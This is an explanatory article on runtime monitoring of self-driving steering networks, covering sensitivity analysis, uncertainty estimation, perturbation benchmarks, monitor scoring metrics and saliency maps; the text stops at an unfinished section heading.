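# Sensitivity and uncertainty as runtime safety monitors for self-driving steering networks

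## How a steering network works and why it needs a monitor

A steering network is a neural network that maps camera images directly to steering commands. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, and in the car it produces a new command many times a second. The command itself doesn't show whether it is right. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the network while the car drives and raises an alarm when the situation looks unsafe, so that the car can slow down, stop or hand over to its driver. Two candidate signals for the monitor are sensitivity, which is how much the command changes when the image changes, and uncertainty, a number that should rise when the network's prediction is less reliable.

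Learned steering goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a tiny network that steered a vehicle from road images. In the early 2000s, a project called DAVE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, put a larger network in a radio-controlled car. The car drove about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. The chip maker NVIDIA then brought the idea to public roads with DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). By 2017 NVIDIA had renamed the system PilotNet. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues wrote that year in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* that it still needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention.

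### From camera image to steering angle

DAVE-2 takes one frame from a front-facing camera and passes it through nine layers. The first layer rescales the pixel values and stays fixed during training. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns such as the edge of a road. Three of these use 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, which shrinks the image, and the other two use 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and they reduce the result to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters.

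That number is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. NVIDIA chose the inverse because the turning radius is infinite when a car drives straight, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). The angle δ of the front wheels follows from tan δ = L/r, where L is the distance between the axles. An output of 0.02 means a right-hand curve with a radius of 50 metres, which requires a wheel angle of about 3.4 degrees in a car with 3 metres between its axles. Later networks of this type often output the angle itself.

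The training data pair each image with the command that a human driver gave at that moment. By March 2016 NVIDIA had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. The team kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten frames from each second and added extra weight to curves, since otherwise the network would acquire a bias towards driving straight. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

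$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's command for image i and $y_i$ is the human's.

A network that copies good drivers learns little about recovering from mistakes, because good drivers seldom make them. A small error moves the car to a position that the recordings hardly contain, so the next command is worse, and the car slowly drifts off the road. NVIDIA therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, as well as artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. DAVE-2 then steered for about 98% of a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns, and a human safety driver covered the rest.

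### Why one number carries no confidence

Bojarski and colleagues also fed DAVE-2 a picture of a forest with no road in it. The output of the early layers was mostly noise, with nothing useful for steering. The remaining layers still turn that noise into a steering command, which looks just like a command for an open highway. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the more realistic example of a network trained only on highways, which will still return a steering angle for a dirt track.

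Squared error makes the problem worse because the output that minimises it is the average of the drivers' commands. Suppose debris lies in the middle of the lane, and in the training data half the drivers passed it on the left with a command of −0.02 and half on the right with +0.02. The average is zero, which steers the car straight at the debris. An empty straight road, where every driver gave a command of about zero, yields the same output, so the output alone doesn't show whether the drivers agreed.

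There is a statistical way to put this. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, write the loss for a single example as

$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise around the prediction. Ordinary squared-error training amounts to fixing σ at one value for all images. Whatever that value is, it cannot tell a clear image from a murky one. A network can learn to output a separate σ for each image, but as will appear below, that captures only part of what a monitor needs.

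### A car drives into fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tested how lane-keeping networks trained only in clear weather steer in fog. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one network for a highway and another for an arterial road with tighter corners. They judged each drive by its cross-track error, the sideways distance between the car and its intended path, here the centre of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, so the car can stray (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres before it leaves the lane. In fog, the highway network's car strayed by at most 0.40 metres and stayed in its lane, while the arterial network's car left its lane on every lap.

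How big a steering error does that take? A constant error Δδ turns the car gradually away from the lane direction, and the growing heading error in turn pushes it sideways faster and faster. After T seconds at speed v the sideways drift is

$$y(T)=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

with Δδ in radians. The simulated car drove at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph) with 3.005 metres between its axles. An error of 0.84 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, uses up the whole 0.668 metres; an error of 2 degrees does so in about 1.2 seconds. Doubling the speed quadruples the drift. A wild command in a single frame may hardly matter, then, while a slight bias that persists puts the car out of its lane. The formula leaves out the network's own corrections as the view changes, which is why Ghalan and colleagues fitted the 1.85 seconds to the point at which laps on the highway actually began to fail.

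A perturbation is a controlled change to the input image, such as added fog, blur, darkening or sensor noise. Sensitivity is how much the network's output or accuracy changes under a given perturbation. The simplest way to measure it is to compute the steering commands for a clear image and a foggy image of the same scene and take the difference. The clear-image command is only a reference and may itself be wrong, so a network that makes the same steering error in both images has a sensitivity of zero.

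Researchers can measure sensitivity on recorded images in open-loop testing, where the network's commands do not affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, the commands move the car and so change what the camera records next. A network with very low error on recordings can still drive terribly, as Codevilla found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco used both kinds of test on a network modelled on DAVE-2 in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). They perturbed 3,840 recorded frames, then injected the same kinds of perturbation into the live camera stream of a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They measured cross-track error from a reference region built from three undisturbed drives, so their figures are not directly comparable with distances from a lane centre.

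Fog can cause both kinds of uncertainty that Kendall and Gal distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the scene. If fog hides the lane marking, its position is missing from the image, and more training data would not restore it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned. Many different parameter settings fit the clear-weather images about equally well but can produce different steering in fog. Training on foggy images would reduce this uncertainty. Ghalan and colleagues also trained networks on a mix of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. These stayed in lane in fog on both roads, which suggests that a good part of the trouble on the arterial came from epistemic uncertainty. However, the mixed network strayed 0.59 metres on the arterial, close to the 0.668-metre limit. It was also a wider network than its clear-weather counterpart, which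 may explain some of the improvement.

This distinction matters for a monitor because a network that outputs its own σ for each image is estimating aleatoric uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal show cannot by itself identify out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty compare several slightly different versions of the network.

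*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a monitor should not simply detect out-of-distribution images, because some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones still produce errors. The fog drives support the first point. Neither clear-weather network was trained on fog, yet only one left its lane. A monitor that stopped the car for every foggy image would have needlessly stopped the highway car, which stayed in its lane.

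### What the monitor has to do

The monitor computes a score for each image or short sequence of images and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The alarm must come early enough for the car to act. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) divides each drive into windows of about one second, keeps the highest score in each window, and checks for an alarm one, two or three seconds before the car leaves the track. It cites earlier work in the same simulator, which reported that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. The car travels about 40 metres in that time.

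This gap between alarm and failure is called the lead time. If a steering error of 2 degrees carries the car in the fog out of its lane in 1.2 seconds, a monitor that reacts only after the error begins cannot give three seconds' warning. To do that, it has to react to the fog, or to the network's difficulty with the fog, before the steering goes wrong.

Researchers score monitors by counting. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 one-second windows of driving:

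| | Failure follows | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flagged (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a real failure (40 of 135, or about 30%). The false alarm rate is the share of safe windows that set off an alarm (95 of 950, or 10%). With one-second windows, that means a needless alarm every ten seconds of safe driving, on average.

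Precision also depends on how often failures happen, and they are usually far more frequent in test sets than on ordinary roads. If the same 50 failures were spread over 10,000 windows, the monitor's recall and false alarm rate would stay the same, but it would raise 995 false alarms and its precision would fall to about 4%.

Grewal and colleagues combine recall and precision in a single figure, the F₃ score, which weights recall heavily because a missed failure costs more than a false alarm:

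$$F_3=\frac{10\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{9\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The monitor in the table scores 0.68, which looks respectable even though seven out of ten of its alarms are false. Grewal and colleagues take the safe windows from normal sunny drives, so their count of false alarms leaves out needless alarms in fog that the car would have handled.

All of these figures change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but raises more false alarms, which Ferreira and colleagues describe as a trade between added safety and lost availability. AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four safe cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in 10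 of the 12 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing signals, but a car has to run with a single threshold, and AUROC does not show that any threshold gives an acceptable mix of missed failures and false alarms.

### Steering networks and planners in 2026

NVIDIA later stopped using a single steering angle as its network's output. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the slope, that it doesn't show where the car is meant to go next, and that it is hard to combine with obstacle detection. The later PilotNet is a planner, a driving model that outputs a path for the next few seconds instead of a single command, and a separate controller follows that path. Early PilotNet drove about 10 km between human takeovers on one New Jersey highway.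 The 2020 version averaged about 500 km on highways, though the training data and the network had changed as well as the output.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's move from camera-to-steering networks to planners that also model the surrounding traffic, and then to vision-language-action models, which combine images, language and motion in one system. It still lists uncertainty-aware planning and runtime safety assurance among the open problems.

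Steering networks are still the standard networks used in research on monitors. *Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization to Find Lightweight CNN Models for Autonomous Steering* (2026) searches for better small designs, and *FLUID* (2026) uses steering in a simulator to test a new architecture. Their small size is probably much of the reason, since it allows studies that would be difficult with a large planner. Grewal and colleagues trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 for one study, each under 5 megabytes, and Ghalan and colleagues chose small networks because their mathematical proofs take more computation as networks grow.

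The two kinds of uncertainty, the counting measures and the need for closed-loop testing should carry over to planners, because they do not depend on what the network outputs. Thresholds, lead times and the ranking of signals need fresh tests, and sensitivity would have to compare two whole paths instead of two numbers. Planners also offer signals that steering networks lack. Many score a set of candidate paths, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates uncertainty from how evenly the scores spread over the top 32. The paper describes the result as a heuristic, not a calibrated failure probability. If it were calibrated, about 20% of the moments given a 20% risk would end in failure. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a vision-language-action model's path matches the manoeuvre the model has just described in words, which is impossible for a steering network because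 it produces no words.

One comparison suggests that monitor rankings may not transfer between driving networks. On DAVE-2, Grewal and colleagues found that the best uncertainty scores, which require access to the network, predicted failures better than a monitor that used only the camera images. For the planner VAD, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that simple baselines using only the planner's outputs and the car's visible state beat monitors that used the planner's internal signals. It also reports that adding those signals to the baselines brought no clear gain.

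## How image changes alter the steering

A sensitivity analysis extends the comparison between a clear and a foggy image to many scenes and many kinds of perturbation, each at several strengths, to find which changes disturb the steering most. Different kinds of perturbation are hard to compare because their strengths are measured in different units. Blur is measured by its width in pixels and noise by its standard deviation in brightness levels, so these numbers alone don't show whether a blur of 6 changes the image more than noise of 50.

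Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed a common scale in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* and used it to decide which perturbed images to train on. They used only recorded images. In later studies, the network drove, first in simulators and then in a full-size car, and the perturbations ranked rather differently by how dangerous they were.

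### Nine perturbations on one scale

Shen and colleagues worked mainly with NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network and with recordings from four collections of real driving. They chose nine perturbations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. Their idea was that simple changes add up to complicated ones, so that frost, for example, is roughly a mixture of water drops, blur and whitening. For the six colour channels, a strength α between 0 and 1 moves each pixel's value v towards one end of the channel's range:

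$$v' = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)v$$

Here c is the end value, usually 0 for darkening and 255 for lightening. Lightening with α = 0.2 turns a value of 100 into 131. At α = 1 every pixel has the same value, so the channel holds no information.

The network's mean accuracy on the altered images was computed for each perturbation and strength. Mean accuracy is the share of images on which the predicted steering angle is within a given tolerance of the human driver's, averaged over six tolerances (1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees). A network that is 5 degrees off on every image meets four of the six and scores 67%. Because the driver's angle is the reference, a perturbation that changes the predicted angle without moving it further from the driver's does not lower the score.

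The common scale is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which researchers normally use to judge computer-generated pictures. It measures how far apart two sets of images are. Both sets go through Inception v3, an image-recognition network, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The next step is to compute the mean μ of these numbers for each set, and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The distance is then

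$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If each image yielded only one number, the formula would shrink to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for clear images, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for blurred ones, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10.

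Sensitivity is the slope of mean accuracy (MA) against this distance:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\partial\,\text{MA}}{\partial\,\text{FID}}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a brightening and a blur both have an FID of 40, but the brightening lowers accuracy by 10 points and the blur lowers it by 1. Over that range, the network is ten times as sensitive to brightening as to blur.

Steering was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise. Changes to any of the six colour channels mattered more than blur, noise or distortion. On one of the four collections, the network scored about 88% under the mildest perturbations. A blur with a standard deviation of 5.9 pixels, which smears fine detail badly, lowered the score only to 86%. Lightening the brightness channel lowered it to 70% at α = 0.2 and to 39% at α = 1. Blur may have less effect partly because it leaves the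 road's edges in roughly the right place. Darkening and lightening the same channel had different effects at the same FID, so FID does not capture everything that matters for steering.

That is unsurprising, because Inception v3 was trained to recognise objects in photographs, and two perturbations that change its features equally may hide the lane to very different degrees. FID also compares whole sets of images. It can rank fog against glare but cannot score a single camera frame, so this form of sensitivity cannot serve as a runtime monitor as it stands. *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) uses the same slope for a different task, labelling every pixel of an image, and replaces FID with KID, a related distance that also compares sets of images.

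### How the analysis guided training

Shen and colleagues set their test strengths close together where accuracy fell steeply and farther apart where it hardly changed. They used five strengths each for blur, noise and distortion, and ten for each colour channel, five darker and five lighter.

They then trained the network in rounds. In each round, they found the strength of each of the nine perturbations at which the current network did worst. They added nine sets of images perturbed at those strengths to the clean images, trained for a while, and searched again, since the worst strengths change as the network improves. At the end, they trained briefly on clean images alone and stopped if overall accuracy began to fall.

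On the same collection of recordings, mean accuracy rose by an average of 24 points under single perturbations, 22 points under combinations of them, 14 points under kinds that the network had never trained on, such as snow and fog, and 2 points on clean images. Adding all the perturbed images to the training set, without the sensitivity analysis, gave gains of 20, 12 and 8 points on the three perturbed tests. The full method also included an extra branch in the network that processes the image's frequencies, and without that branch its gains were 21, 18 and 9 points. Choosing the worst strengths therefore added about 6 points under combined perturbations and about 1 point on each of the other two perturbed tests. The method also passed the final scores of its competitors after a tenth of their training time.

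*AutoJoin* (2022), a later training method for the same task, argues that searching for strengths with FID adds complexity and that training on a fixed set of strengths limits how well the network generalises. It uses FID only to set the maximum strength. A fixed set also limits testing, because results at five strengths don't show how the network behaves between them. Only a mathematical proof can cover the whole range.

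### The same perturbations in a simulator

These accuracy figures do not measure whether a car would have stayed on the road. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, had versions of DAVE-2 drive while a program altered every camera frame. They collected 38 kinds of perturbation from the literature and kept 32, excluding one that took too long to compute and those that would also defeat a human driver, such as turning the road upside down.

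They also used a different scale. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer make out the scene, took the level just before that as strength 5, and divided the range into five equal steps. This is more subjective than FID, but it is a practical way to test whether the network fails on images that a person can still read.

One network was trained for the Udacity simulator and another for Donkey Car, which simulates a 1:16-scale model car. Each network controlled both steering and throttle. In each simulator, each perturbation was tested at five strengths on ten roads, for a total of 50 drives. Without perturbations, both networks completed every road. The table gives the share of drives completed under some of the perturbations.

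| Perturbation | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 94% | 94% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |

In the 2025 benchmark, brightness changes were about as harmless as blur, though they were the worst perturbation on Shen and colleagues' recordings. The range of strengths most likely explains the difference. Shen and colleagues went as far as giving every pixel the same brightness, while the benchmark stopped where a person could no longer make out the scene. But the networks and roads also differed, and a drop in accuracy on recordings doesn't necessarily mean the car would leave the road.

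The perturbations also had different effects in the two simulators. Snow stopped 35 of 50 drives in Udacity and two in Donkey Car, while contrast changes were far more harmful in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to how the simulators move the car. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car computes the position directly from the commands. Each simulator also had its own network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the simulator. Either way, a ranking of perturbations applies only to the network, car and roads tested.

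All 27 failures under increased saturation in Donkey Car were time-outs, meaning the car did not finish within 200 seconds. The benchmark attributes them to the throttle commands rather than the steering.

Training on perturbed images helped here as well, even though few of the perturbations resembled real weather. On new roads in the Udacity simulator, the share of drives completed rose from 14% to 57% in the simulator's own fog and from 35% to 78% in its snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather, which suggests the network had improved on unfamiliar roads in general. The steering became less smooth in most conditions.

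*PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes the testing tool from this benchmark. In closed-loop tests, the tool can start each perturbation at a low strength and raise it until the car fails. This finds the strength that causes failure without testing every strength.

### From recordings to a full-size car

In the 2026 study on the Volkswagen Passat, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 perturbations. Of these, 41 altered the camera images that the steering network receives. The other 31 altered data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A separate driving system uses this data to detect obstacles and plan a path around them.

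The tests had three stages. The team first applied the perturbations to recorded data and measured how much the network's commands differed from those it gave on the unaltered images. They then replayed the recordings on the car's computers to see which perturbations ran fast enough to use live, with a limit of 33 milliseconds per camera frame. Five camera perturbations were too slow, including fog at 288 milliseconds, so the network never drove the Passat in synthetic fog. In the last stage, the car drove at a fixed 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings while the program altered the live images. The team started at strength 5 and tried weaker settings only if the drive failed.

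Two perturbations show how much results on recordings can differ from results on the road. A high-pass filter removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps fine detail such as edges. On the recordings, it barely disturbed the steering. The mean squared error was 0.10 squared radians of steering-wheel rotation at all strengths, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 18 degrees. But on the road, at strength 5, the car collided after completing 96% of the route. Synthetic raindrops produced a mean squared error of 0.80 on the recordings, eight times as large, yet the car completed the route at strength 5.

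The car's path gave little warning of the collision. Until 5 metres before the collision (0.9 seconds at 20 km/h), the car under the high-pass filter had strayed an average of 0.80 metres from the reference region, slightly less than in its successful drive at strength 4 (0.83 metres). Under raindrops it strayed an average of 1.11 metres and still finished. A monitor that tracked only average deviation would have ranked the raindrops drive as more dangerous almost until impact.

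Two drives are anecdotes, of course. The full results are kinder to the recordings. Grouping the 36 camera perturbations that ran fast enough by their average error on the recordings gives this picture:

| Mean squared error on recordings | Perturbations | Failed at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.10 to 1.0 | 22 | 9 |
| Below 0.10 | 8 | 0 |

The error on the recordings predicted failures well at the extremes. Every perturbation with a very large error caused a failure, and none with a very small error did. Most perturbations fall between these extremes, where the error did little to predict failure. The high-pass filter is at the low end of this middle range.

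This fits the correlation of 0.56 that Lambertenghi and colleagues report between recorded error and failure rate, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. They also report that none of the five settings with the largest recorded errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. This lack of overlap probably means little, because the number of drives works out at about one per setting. A setting's failure rate is therefore usually either 0 or 100%, and the top five come from a long list of ties. Having so few drives is also a reason not to rely too heavily on any single row of the results, including the high-pass collision.

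The test design also assumes that weaker settings are safer, because it starts at strength 5 and stops after a success. The recorded error grew steadily with strength for most camera perturbations, but it shrank for one that draws the outlines of objects over the image. The car completed the route with that perturbation at strength 5, so the driving tests skipped the weaker settings, which had disturbed the network more.

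In the LiDAR system, lost detections were even less closely linked to driving failures. Thinning out the laser points removed about a quarter of the detections on the recordings, yet the car completed the route even with the thinning at full strength. Scattered impulse noise left more than 96% of the detections in place, but the car failed at every noise strength. During the drives, the team saw detections of parked cars disappear and reappear between frames, which an average over frames does not show.

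### Fine-tuning and real rain

The team then retrained the steering network on its original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. To compare the original and retrained networks under real disturbances, they drove the full street three times with each network in each condition.

| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
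| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Perturbations that often look nothing like mud or glare produced a large improvement. The network was trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons and with different parked cars, so the result does not show how well it would perform on other streets.

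In the raindrops row, real raindrops stopped the original network all three times, although it had earlier completed its drive with synthetic raindrops at full strength. The longer route this time may account for some of the difference. Even so, passing a sensitivity test with a synthetic perturbation is weak evidence that a network can handle the corresponding real weather.

In the mud, the original network failed every time, even though it steered more smoothly than the fine-tuned one. A monitor that looked for twitchy steering, an obvious warning sign, would have wrongly flagged the fine-tuned network instead.

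### What an average leaves out

The recorded error is not very informative in the middle range, partly because squaring removes the sign. In the fog example, a steady error of 2 degrees carries the simulated car out of its lane in about 1.2 seconds. If the error instead flips between left and right on every frame, the mean squared error is the same, but at 30 frames per second the car moves only about 2 centimetres in that time.

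An average also doesn't show where the error occurs, which matters because the same deviation would be harmless on an empty straight but cause a collision beside a parked car. The Passat's failures clustered at a few points on the street, including one near the end, about where the high-pass drive failed.

Codevilla had found the same weakness when comparing networks instead of perturbations. Across 45 networks in CARLA, the correlation between mean squared steering error on recordings and driving success had a magnitude of only 0.39, even after leaving out the half with the largest errors. Two of the networks had similar errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a brief, large mistake in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

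Better measurements narrow the gap. Using the absolute error instead of its square raised Codevilla's correlation to 0.61. Adding recordings from side-facing cameras, while keeping the squared error as the measure, raised it to 0.77, presumably because those images resemble what a car sees once it has drifted off course. Summing the errors over successive frames should catch a steady bias, but it did not improve the correlation. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) extends this idea by feeding the predicted commands through a model of the car's motion and measuring how far the resulting path departs from the correct one. This path error tracked driving success better than errors in the separate commands did.

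Even for planners, which output a path, a smaller error on recordings does not always mean better driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving models both on recordings and while driving. The model with the largest error on recordings was also the worst driver, but VAD, which had the smallest error, drove worse than UniAD. *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated crash tests with a stopped, an oncoming or a crossing vehicle, in which UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. Planners are also sensitive to appearance. *The Constant Eye* (2026) used an image generator to change the look of driving scenes while leaving the road layout almost untouched, and found the tested models fragile. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared fog, snow and brightness changes and found that snow degraded planning most on average, which matches the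 result for the steering network in Udacity but not the one in Donkey Car.

Average sensitivity is therefore useful for identifying perturbations that are almost certain to cause trouble and for choosing training images. It cannot rank moderate perturbations by danger, and a low average does not show that a perturbation is safe on the road. It also cannot serve as a runtime alarm, because it describes how a network responds to a condition over thousands of frames, while a monitor has to judge each frame as it arrives. To do that, the monitor would have to perturb each live image and compare the steering commands, or examine which parts of the image the command depends on.

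## Which parts of the image control the steering

A monitor can measure sensitivity on a single live frame without trying out perturbations one by one. The local sensitivity of a steering network to a pixel is the gradient

$$g_i=\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial x_i}$$

where δ is the predicted steering angle and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel i. It tells how fast the angle changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that guides training, yields the gradient for every pixel at once. Plotting the size of each $g_i$ at the pixel's position gives a gradient map, the simplest kind of saliency map, which is a picture of the pixels that matter most to the output.

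### What a gradient map shows

Take an imaginary camera with two pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a network that computes

$$\delta=8\max(0,\;x_1-0.4)+x_2$$

in degrees. The max acts as a switch that turns negative values into zero, as most convolutional networks do after each layer. With both pixels at 0.5, the angle is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 degrees and the gradient is (8, 1), so the map shows the left pixel eight times as strongly as the right one.

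If the left pixel brightens by 0.05, the gradient correctly predicts an increase of 0.4 degrees. If the pixel darkens by 0.3, the gradient predicts a drop of 2.4 degrees, but the angle falls by only 0.8 because the switch closes when the pixel's brightness reaches 0.4. The gradient can also underestimate a pixel's effect, which is more worrying. In an image where the left pixel starts at 0.3, its gradient is zero and the map shows it as black, but brightening it by 0.3 adds 1.6 degrees.

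*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes gradient maps for image classifiers and treats the gradient as a linear approximation near one image. Fog or a deep shadow changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, so a gradient map cannot replace the fog tests.

The maps are also hard to read. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that they tend to be noisy and describes a smoother alternative, Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a late convolutional layer. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) drew saliency maps for an NVIDIA-style network trained with three levels of augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Lane markings stood out at the lowest level, the middle level gave a noisier map, and the highest level gave an almost empty one. The network trained at the highest level also predicted poorly,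 so low sensitivity again did not mean good steering.

### Average and worst-case changes

The gradient also helps explain why random noise did so little harm in most of the earlier tests. For a small change to the image, the angle shifts by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. Random changes push the angle both ways and mostly cancel. Let ε be the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), ‖g‖ the length of the gradient, and d the number of values in the image. Then

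$$\text{typical random shift}\approx\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt d},\qquad \text{largest possible shift}\approx\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$$

A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, so the worst change of a given size moves the steering angle about 220 times (the square root of 49,152) as far as a typical random change. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar result for networks that sort images into classes. If the boundary between the classes is not too curved, random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the predicted class, where d is the number of values in the image.

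A network can therefore have low average sensitivity but high worst-case sensitivity. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) showed this for steering in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* by making small, deliberately chosen changes to 100 road images. In one example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, although the two pictures look much alike. The squared error grew by a factor of 2.4 for the median image and 69 for the worst, where the error itself became about eight times as large. The attacker in this study knew the network completely and could alter the camera data inside the car.

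Those images were recorded. In closed-loop simulation, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues found in *AD²* (2026) that deliberate camera disturbances cut the driving scores of two newer driving systems by up to 99%.

Ordinary weather is very unlikely to produce the worst possible change to the image, so for everyday driving the worst case is best treated as an upper limit. A monitor could compute ‖g‖ for every frame, but ‖g‖ gives that limit only for tiny changes, for the same reason that the two-pixel prediction failed.

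### NVIDIA's salient objects

The best-known map for a steering network does not use gradients at all. In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues wanted to see on a screen in the test car what PilotNet was responding to, so the method had to run live. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, had already set out the reasoning. A large gradient can go with a small actual contribution, so they worked with activations, the strengths of the responses inside the network. Deep layers respond mostly to what matters for the output but have low resolution, while shallow layers are sharp but full of irrelevant detail. The method combines them as follows:

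1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, where a feature map is the grid of responses from one filter. This leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the one before it, and multiply the two point by point.
3. Enlarge the result and multiply it by the next map, and so on back to the input image. Rescale the final mask to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a lane marking has an activation of 0.5 in a shallow layer and 0.8 in a deep one, while a line on a pedestrian crossing has 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.40 for the marking and 0.09 for the crossing line, so the marking dominates the mask even though the crossing line was stronger in the shallow layer. PilotNet's masks similarly highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but left out a crossing line. On a road without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge. They also highlighted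 a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that was probably never in the training data.

The team then tested whether the highlighted objects controlled the steering. They took the regions where the mask exceeded a threshold and widened them by 30 pixels. In 200 images, they shifted only these regions sideways, then only the background, then the whole image, and recorded the median change in the predicted 1/r. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

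This check matters because the mask alone would be weak evidence. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) argues that the method ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the features into a command. Reversing the sign of the last layer would make the car steer the opposite way but leave the mask unchanged. The shift test avoids that problem by measuring the network's output. However, its result is a median, which reveals little about any single frame, and the 30-pixel margin includes much of the surroundings in the "salient" part.

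The check also does not test whether the steering was correct. If a network followed a tar seam instead of the lane marking, the mask would highlight the seam, and shifting the seam would shift the steering. The method would then pass its check even as the car drifted out of its lane.

### Features inside a planner

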